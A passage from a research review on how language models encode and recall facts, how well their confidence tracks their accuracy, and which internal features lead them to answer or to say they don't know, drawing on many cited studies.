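| Recalled directly, out of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |

Out of 100 rare facts, then, about 5 are missing and about 35 are encoded but not recalled.

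Whether a model can recall a fact it has encoded also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions correctly for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When given multiple-choice options, however, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

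The 95 to 98% figure depends on where the facts came from. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in their training text, and the researchers wanted facts that even small models might have stored. Requiring a search engine to confirm each answer also favours facts that appear on several websites. Even the largest models in Li's test often failed on questions about obscure computer scientists, which suggests that many facts outside Wikipedia are missing from the models.

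### What the passage gives away

Both encoding questions include a passage, with a median length of 100 words, that never contains the answer. The passage may help the model recall a stored fact, as the researchers intend, or it may contain enough clues for the model to guess a fact it never stored.

The researchers tried to prevent models from guessing the missing words from the rest of the passage. Their instructions were to reject, for instance, a passage saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg if the missing words are "South Africa". This kind of check removed almost two thirds of the candidates. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so not every model can work out the answers from the passages.

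They also raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so a model passed for a fact only if all its graded answers to at least one encoding question were correct. The strongest models still passed for nearly all facts. That makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but a strong model could infer the right answer from the clues every time. A cleaner control would use passages about events after the model's training, where the model could succeed only by inference.

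Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied the same problem with a much smaller cue. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions. They started each reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

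Even one token can reveal an answer. A model that hasn't stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still produce "Paris" if given the letter "P". So the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer and tested each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They chose questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability.

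Both the right token and the wrong token usually changed the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right token changed it on 74% of questions and the wrong token on 78%, so following a cue isn't evidence that the model knows the answer. But the four models tested continued more confidently after the right token than after the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore seem to involve stored facts, while others may be good guesses from a hint.

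Sok and colleagues also let Llama 3.1 8B answer 16 times with written reasoning and no cue. It answered correctly at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat this as WikiProfile's criterion for an encoded fact, but WikiProfile doesn't allow written reasoning when it tests encoding. A model is also more likely to get one right answer in 16 attempts by luck than a majority of right answers in eight.

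### How the counting rule widens the gap

WikiProfile sets a lenient standard for encoding and a strict one for knowledge. It counts a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two questions, but as known only if the model succeeds on all four.

Requiring a model to pass only one of two encoding questions but all four knowledge questions can by itself produce a large gap. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it passes at least one encoding question for $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and all four knowledge questions for $0.9^4 = 66\%$. The gap is 33 points, although every question is equally hard.

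The rule can also exaggerate the contrast between popular and rare facts. Suppose the chance of passing each question is 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| At least one of two | 99.8% | 97.8% | 2 points |
| All four | 81% | 52% | 29 points |

These examples treat answers as independent, but a model that answers one wording of a question correctly will usually answer another correctly too. The true effect is smaller, though in the same direction. The encoding gap also looks small partly because both rates are close to 100%, but Gemini 3 Pro lacks 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an elevenfold difference.

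The comparison of direct and reverse questions doesn't have this problem, because the model has to pass two questions in each direction. The counting rule affects how common recall failures appear, but a model that answers correctly in one context and wrongly in another has still failed to recall something it can produce.

Other checks make it unlikely that noise or bad grading explains the result. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled answers. The researchers also reviewed the 237 facts on which four strong models all failed the same question, and removed 43 because the questions were poor.

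### Picking the answer from a list

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues from the multiple-choice results that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. It claims that if models can recognise the answer to a reverse question, they must have stored the association in both directions. This claim conflicts with the evidence that training stores each direction separately.

But the options may let a model avoid the reverse direction. For the question about Paterson's band, they are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall the bassist of Love and Money, which is the direct question, and match the name to Paterson. It can check up to four bands this way, so it could choose correctly even with no link from Paterson to the band.

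The wrong options may also be easier to rule out in the reverse question. One of them, Friends Again, already appears in the question as the musicians' former band. In the direct version, two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, formed Love and Money with Paterson. If this example is typical, it would help explain why most models did better on reverse questions.

So the multiple-choice results fit one-way storage as well as two-way storage. WikiProfile's encoding questions don't settle this either, since both ask for the entity that comes second in the text. Passing them shows that the model can get from the band to Paterson. When it then fails the reverse question, WikiProfile classes this as a recall failure because the fact is encoded in some form, but the link from Paterson to the band may be missing.

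A model can do fairly well on multiple-choice questions about facts it could not have stored. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, on events after its cutoff date. They removed every question that any of the three answered correctly in any of 11 open-ended attempts. The largest model still got about 44% of the remaining questions right when it could choose from a list, compared with 80 to 83% for material from its training text.

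*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when models failed to recall the right answer, they also failed to recognise it in 62.2% of cases. They recognised it in the other 37.8%.

Fine-tuning can also damage recall without lowering multiple-choice scores. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on one specialised domain cut its score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed stable or rose slightly. Those benchmarks test different facts, so the comparison doesn't show that the model could still recognise the trivia answers it no longer produced.

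### Reading the answer from inside the network

Instead of asking the model more questions, researchers can look for the fact in its internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

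Answers can be scored using the model's output, such as the probability of writing each answer, or using a classifier that takes the vectors inside the network as input. Knowledge is called hidden if the classifier's score ranks answers better than every output score.

One example is a question to Gemma 2 9B about which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six answers are right and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

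| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

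The model would almost always answer "BMW", while the classifier puts both right answers at the top.

The full study covered three models with seven to nine billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was not among them. On average, the classifier's score was 40% higher than the best output score, so an output score of 0.50 would correspond to a classifier score of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

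In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers used the classifier to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. When they also added the right answers missing from the samples, it reached 32%. Most of the possible improvement was therefore unavailable because the model never generated the answers the classifier would have chosen. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that a right answer can have such a low probability that the model rarely generates it.

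Like a multiple-choice test, this method supplies the answer and requires only a judgement. The classifier is also trained on labelled examples, so its judgements may reflect something other than the fact. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of its training and compared different answers to the same question, so detecting that a question was hard couldn't improve the ranking.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. In a controlled test where models judged whether something was valid, the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" already contained most of what a classifier could find. The classifier's advantage was 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The models still gave many wrong answers because their scores were shifted towards the same answer on every item. Correcting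 this shift with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in the smaller model and from 85% to 94% in the larger one.

A constant shift can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because it doesn't change the order in which a model ranks answers. A more relevant finding is that a simple method using ten surface features of the text matched or beat the internal classifiers on new data, when the answers were ones that models had written themselves. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the right answers that the models never produced came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the models. A difference in style could have helped the classifier, though nobody has shown that it did.

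Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on facts about entities that appeared only once in its training text. A classifier that read the model's internal states reached 84%, while the model expressed the facts only 54% of the time, and the difference shrank in larger models. These results suggest that even a single mention can leave a trace that the model's answers don't show. The two figures measure different tasks, though, so the difference between them isn't the share of facts that are hidden.

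### Facts the model knows but doesn't use

A model can also fail to use a fact that it recalls easily when asked for it. Hu and colleagues tested this with their Scientist QA questions, in which one detail decides between two similar scientists. For each pair, they also asked separately about the fact that rules out the wrong scientist and about whether the detail fits the right one.

The table shows how often the models answered both separate questions correctly when they were set to do more thinking.

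| Model | Both right, all questions | Both right, wrong choices only | Both wrong, wrong choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 45% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 53% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 80% | 0% |

With less or no thinking, the models answered both questions correctly in 55 to 78% of the cases where they had chosen the wrong scientist. Missing facts therefore can't explain most of these errors.

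Knowing both facts still matters, or the first two columns would be the same. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it answered both separate questions correctly and 37% of the time when it didn't. Gemini's 80% looks less striking because it knew both facts for nearly every pair and made only 92 errors in total. Gemini had also helped write the questions, which may have made them easier for it.

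When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare two people when given the facts, but they often failed to recall the deciding fact when the question didn't ask for it directly.

WikiProfile would not detect this problem, because each of its questions asks for the fact itself. A model could answer all ten questions correctly and still fail to use the fact in a longer task.

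### When does a fact count as missing?

However many times a model fails to produce a fact, the fact may still be stored, whereas one reliable success shows that the model can reach it. Kim and colleagues make this explicit in a test that rewords a question 30 times and also varies the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version gets the right answer, they class the fact as accessible. If none does, the fact may be absent, or they may not have tried the right wording. The share of facts that no version recovers is therefore an upper limit on the share that is out of reach for this kind of prompting.

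About ten rewordings were enough in practice, since their labels agreed well with those from all 30. The need for several rewordings is consistent with WikiProfile's finding that wording made no significant difference, because WikiProfile compared overall success rates for two wordings, and these can stay the same even if individual facts switch between right and wrong.

Counting a fact as accessible after any correct answer is generous, however. Among the facts that Kim and colleagues class as accessible, a Gemma model answered the typical one correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and a Llama model in 13%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that picks a birth month at random each time has a 93% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. WikiProfile requires more than half the graded answers to be correct, which would exclude almost all such luck, but also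 facts that a model has stored and only occasionally recalls.

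## How sure do models appear when they fail to reach a fact?

A model that can't reach a fact usually writes an answer anyway, and the wording rarely shows how close it came to writing something else. To find out how sure the model was, researchers have to look at the probabilities it assigned to the answer, repeat the question, or ask it to rate its confidence as a number.

### Spread and concentrated errors

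Suppose a model answers "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" with a wrong name and no hedge. It may have given 1,000 names a probability of 0.001 each and written one of them, which is a spread error. Or it may have given the wrong name a probability of 0.6 and 400 other names 0.001 each, which is a concentrated error. The reader sees the same unflagged error in both cases, but the confidence measures differ.

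| Measure | Spread error | Concentrated error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Ten samples | Usually ten different names | About six copies of the wrong name and four other names |
| Semantic entropy of those samples | 2.30 | 1.23 |

Flagging every answer with a probability below 0.5 catches the spread error but misses the concentrated one. Repeated sampling also exposes the spread error, since there is a 96% chance that all ten sampled names differ. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would catch the concentrated error, but it would also flag every right answer the model gives a probability of 0.6, because the readings for such an answer would be the same as for the error.

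A model's stated confidence and P(True), the probability it assigns to its answer being true, aren't determined by the answer's token probabilities. The model produces both in a further step, so it could give 95% to a wrong name whether the token probabilities were concentrated on that name or spread across several. If they were concentrated, the model may still catch the error in that step by retrieving something it missed when first answering. If they were spread out, it may approve a wrong answer that the token probabilities would have revealed as doubtful.

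A model that assigns most of its probability to one wrong answer isn't necessarily miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about 40% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.6.

Some common shortcuts make a spread error look concentrated. If 600 of the 1,000 names begin with "John", the first token has a probability of 0.6 even though no full name has more than 0.001. Averaging over tokens can mislead in the same way. A name whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.002, 0.5 and 1 has a probability of 0.001, but its average token probability is about 0.5.

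### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well confidence measures catch errors that a model repeats. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's first answer. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they tested how well each measure distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that vary. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two sets of questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

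| Measure | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses by definition, because it measures disagreement among samples and the researchers selected errors whose samples all agree. The drop in the other three rows is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. P(True) and the classifier still caught some repeated errors, which suggests that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer but still show some sign elsewhere that it is wrong.

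A model can repeat the same wrong answer even when it assigns that answer a probability well below 1. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results, making probable tokens even more probable. If every name in the earlier example is a single token, the wrong name's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.999, and all 15 samples agree 98% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, they would all agree in only about one in 2,000 sets of 15 samples.

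Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but mention common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. If these were the cause, different models should often make the same errors, but Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. The comparison is uneven, though, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have known more of the answers.

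### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some of those repeated errors may concern facts the models never stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked only at facts the models could produce. They kept questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, both when it always chose the most probable token and when it sampled with some randomness. Then they asked the same questions in a different setting and collected the ones the model now got wrong.

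The experiments used two prompts. In one, the user writes like a child who has a big school project, finds some of the material hard and asks for help. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. The model answers as Bob, and the prompt states that guessing is better than not answering. Both prompts also include a worked example meant to steer the model towards a correct answer.

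The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Using the natural mix, in which right answers are more common, would have lowered the threshold and raised this share.

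Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were more certain of their errors than base models. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

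These errors also tended to recur on the same questions. With certainty measured by first-token probability, Llama made high-certainty errors in both settings on 27% of the trivia questions where it made one in either. The overlap was less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% for random sets. Chance variation therefore doesn't explain the errors, but the result doesn't show what makes those questions prone to them.

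The 10 to 40% figure is a share of errors, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see a confident error. The study used prompts meant to induce errors, and the Alice and Bob prompt explicitly discourages the model from abstaining. It also calls Alice the smarter student, so a model answering as Bob may be playing someone who gets things wrong. The child prompt doesn't have this problem and gave similar results. But the models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the study didn't isolate reverse or two-hop questions.

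### Reverse questions

No published study appears to have measured calibration separately on reverse questions. The closest evidence comes from Berglund and colleagues, who found that models given a description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. In one run of the largest GPT-3 model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000.

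These numbers show that the right name had almost no probability, but not how the rest was distributed. The model could have spread it over tens of thousands of names or put 0.6 on a single wrong one. The average log-probability for random names wouldn't reveal which. If one of 30 names had a probability of 0.6 and the other 29 had log-probabilities of −10.6, the average would still be about −10.3.

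In the experiment with instructions, Llama models correctly answered up to 7% of the reversed questions, more than they would have by choosing at random among the answers they had been trained on. Berglund and colleagues attribute this to the answers being related in meaning to the questions, so a model could do better than chance by giving a learned answer on a similar topic. This weakly suggests that the models favour some wrong answers over others, but the accuracy figures don't show by how much.

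The kind of error probably depends on what else the model has learned about the name in the question, although this inference is untested. An invented description leads to no particular name, so training on the forward fact alone should leave the probability spread across names. A real name has other associations, which can produce a concentrated error, as training on "Pfeiffer, then Michelle" did in the one-layer model. Testing this would require recording the full distribution over names for reverse questions, not only the probability of the right one.

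Such a test would also have to allow for questions with several right answers, because reversing a fact often produces one. "Who directed *Jaws*?" has one answer, but "Which film did Steven Spielberg direct?" has dozens. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate as the number of right answers rose, while most measures of its confidence fell. A model that divides its probability among 30 Spielberg films gives each one a low probability, even though any of them would be a correct answer.

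### Two-hop questions

No one appears to have measured calibration on two-hop questions that a model must answer without writing out steps. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, and shortcut associations can favour one familiar city. If a model gives the same predictable wrong answer to many questions of a kind, it probably assigns that answer a high probability. This is an inference, because "Denmark" could be the top answer with a probability of 0.6 or 0.05.

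By contrast, evidence from written reasoning suggests that models are less sure when they make errors. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examined four models with up to about eight billion parameters on seven tasks that required more steps than usual. At the points where the main types of error occurred, the models' probabilities were more spread out in wrong solutions than in right ones. The paper interprets this as competition between a wrong continuation and the right one. But an error in a written step may look different from a failed look-up inside the network.

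Models are also poorly calibrated when they answer multi-hop questions from memory. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.305 for a version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions built to require two Wikipedia passages. This means the model's confidence and accuracy differed by about 31 percentage points on average. With the passages in the prompt, the error was 0.075. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joining facts, because supplying the passages both removes the need for recall and makes the questions easier.

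In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) found that most models became more overconfident as questions required more facts. They gave 11 models chemistry questions that required one to four linked facts and let them search documents up to five times. They called a model overconfident if it stopped after fewer searches than there were facts to find, without enough evidence for an answer. They did not ask the models how sure they were or measure the probability of their answers, so the finding concerns a different kind of confidence.

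Most models stopped early more often as the number of facts in a question rose. GPT-5 showed this tendency most, especially on questions with three or four facts, and it also grew in DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable, and GPT-4o tended to search too long on questions with two or three facts. Accuracy was 61.5% when models stopped early and 74.2% when they stopped at a suitable point.

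Part of this trend follows from the definition. The first search was compulsory, so a model could not stop after fewer searches than there were facts on a one-fact question, but it could on a four-fact question, by stopping after one, two or three. The differences between models on the same questions are better evidence than the overall rise. They show that some models act on incomplete evidence more readily than others, but not that a model is more confident in an answer it recalls from memory when the chain of facts is longer.

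### Wording and stated numbers

A wrong answer would do less harm if the model hedged it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared wording with accuracy on exam questions in several languages. When the wording was strong, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. The Llama models were about equally accurate with strong and weak wording, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the wording about whether an answer was right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure.

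Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 leading models with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer stated at 95% gets a penalty of 0.90, and one stated at 50% gets 0.25. A model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline.

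Models' stated confidence falls too little when questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test with four levels of difficulty, set by how close an answer has to be to count as correct. Models were more overconfident when the margin was narrower. Since only the margin changes between levels, a well-calibrated model should state lower confidence as it narrows.

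Among wrong answers, stated confidence seems to be a weaker warning than disagreement between samples. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly. Stated confidence and P(True) often stayed near the top of the scale, while agreement among samples reached the highest values less often. That fits a spread error, in which the sampled answers differ but the model would give each one high confidence.

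### Stated confidence on rare facts

A well-calibrated model would state lower confidence on rare entities, since it is wrong about them more often. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested something close to this by asking models to recommend products and checking whether the products existed in the shop's catalogue. It grouped users by the popularity of the item they were looking for. From the most to the least popular quarter of Amazon items, the share of recommended products that existed fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for Claude, while average stated confidence hardly changed.

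Recommending a product differs from recalling a fact, but both require the model to produce a name that really exists. These models were too confident overall, and they also failed to lower their confidence where they were weakest, which a high average confidence wouldn't reveal. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would still leave confidence too high for rare items relative to common ones.

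In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models about 750 obscure but true facts, with search and reasoning switched off. Of the replies, 23.6% were both correct and unhedged. The other 76.4% included abstentions and hedged answers as well as confident errors, so that figure isn't an overconfidence rate. Obscure facts were the hardest of the test's four categories on the combined score for restraint and calibration. The other three were invented entities, events after the training cutoff and details removed from a document.

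Across all four categories, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for unhedged answers ranged from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 74 for Gemma 4 31B. The categories cover more than rare facts, and in two of them no unhedged answer could be right, so the gap there equals the model's stated confidence. In a sample of 560 replies, human readers also found that models abstained or hedged about 14 percentage points more often than the automatic labels showed.

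Şenol and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence may not refer to its answer. They told models to report 0 when they gave no answer, but only 7 to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model, came with a 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 often reported 95 to 98% instead, probably meaning that they were sure they should decline. Counting those replies as overconfident would penalize a model for being sure that it didn't know.

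### Does confidence follow fame?

Across Ni and colleagues' questions on film directors, singers and players' birthplaces, the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. To find what raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer, they again used partial correlations, measuring how closely confidence tracked the wrong answer's popularity and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention it together with the subject.

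| Questions | Subject and wrong answer mentioned together | Popularity of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors (6 models) | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Song performers (6 models) | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Players' birthplaces (3 models) | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer that is often mentioned with the subject. The wrong answer's fame alone had a smaller and less consistent effect, which was slightly negative for ChatGPT. Neither fame nor joint mentions predicted confidence in wrong birthplaces, perhaps because nearly all the wrong cities were famous and few articles mentioned them with the player. Among three Qwen2.5 models, the link between confidence and joint mentions was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

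This may be partly due to how Ni and colleagues measured confidence. They averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the later tokens of a famous name are easy to predict. If a model asked about a film director writes "Steven", "Spielberg" is likely to follow, so the average can be high even if the model gave "Steven" little probability. The 0.765 figure therefore doesn't show that most of these were concentrated errors. The probability of the whole name, or the share of samples that agree, would be a better test.

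In multiple-choice questions, the popularity of the option a model picks seems to affect its accuracy more than its confidence. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models picked an obscure, a moderately popular or a very popular option, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure picks to 3% for very popular ones. When the right choice was "None of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

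Fame and knowledge are hard to separate because models know more about famous things. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the two using 100 questions about very popular entities and 100 about obscure ones. The models saw a document with a wrong answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Jeripity Venkata then correlated these ratings with the entity's Wikipedia page views and with whether the model had answered correctly before it saw a document. The table gives the results for models that have no built-in thinking or had it switched off.

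| Model | Correlation with page views | Correlation with earlier correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, confidence followed fame more closely than it followed knowledge. The difference was tiny in DeepSeek, and there was none in Claude. Turning thinking on didn't change this pattern in Claude or Gemini. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because one uses ranks of page views and the other uses a yes-or-no answer. These measures can produce different correlations even if the underlying links are equally strong.

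Among the obscure entities alone, which differ much less in fame, page views were not correlated with confidence (−0.005). An earlier correct answer was still weakly correlated with it (0.134), accounting for about 2% of the variation. The models' ratings therefore carry a little information about the specific fact. Most of the apparent link with fame comes from the difference between the two groups, with ratings around 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones.

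These ratings are limited evidence about recall, because the document gave the models a reason to change them. In one of the three conditions, the models had to answer from the document alone, so they were rating their confidence in the document. Gemini also chose 5 in 91% of its replies, so its ratings varied little. Claude used more of the scale, but it often followed the wrong document with high confidence even when told to rely on its own knowledge.

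## How does a model decide to answer rather than say it does not know?

Low confidence inside a model helps a user only if it leads the model to hedge or decline to answer. Researchers have begun to trace how this happens inside several models. They mostly study the first token of the reply, because it shows whether the model is starting an answer, such as "Basketball", or an abstention, such as "I apologize".

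### A refusal that is on by default

Base models rarely decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, and it wrote "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. With the chat formatting, it apologised and replied that it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features, active in almost any chat prompt, switch this group on, so the model tends to decline by default. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency.

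A question about Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by boosting or suppressing features while leaving the question unchanged.

| Question about | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost the known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
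| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress the known-answer features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost the unknown-name features | Still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost the known-answer features | Hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress the known-answer features | Eventually declines instead of hallucinating |

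The third row doesn't fit the account, because an unfamiliar-name signal should have produced a refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The last two rows come from a natural error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known author. In the Karpathy prompt, several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. The model recognized the name well enough to answer but didn't retrieve a correct paper. Lindsey and colleagues assume that it knew no paper by Karpathy, although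 a different question might have elicited one.

Factors other than name familiarity also affect whether a model says it doesn't know. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asking it for the square root of 27. The model replies that it doesn't know, although it answers correctly without that instruction. The role-playing features and a feature for hard problems both boost the "I don't know" response. A model can therefore abstain on a question it could answer, for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

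### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's vectors into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

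Some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity direction, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity direction. The directions that most clearly separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

To see whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's vectors, a method called steering. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it refuse slightly less often than usual, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was about twice as long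 as the model's own vector at that point, so these tests show that the direction can affect refusals but don't measure how much it normally does.

The directions came from the base model, before any training to refuse. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed.

The same signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, extract facts from an entity's vector, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the entity was well known. An unfamiliar-looking name could therefore both make a stored fact harder to retrieve and make a refusal more likely. This might contribute to the poor recall of facts about rare entities, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test that.

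Steering has an even stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a familiarity direction could raise refusals to 100% for well-known names and lower them to 0% for obscure and invented ones. Steering along a separate direction in later layers suppressed refusals without changing the familiarity signal. Recognising a name and declining to answer are therefore distinct steps, so a model can fail to decline even when it has correctly registered a name as unfamiliar.

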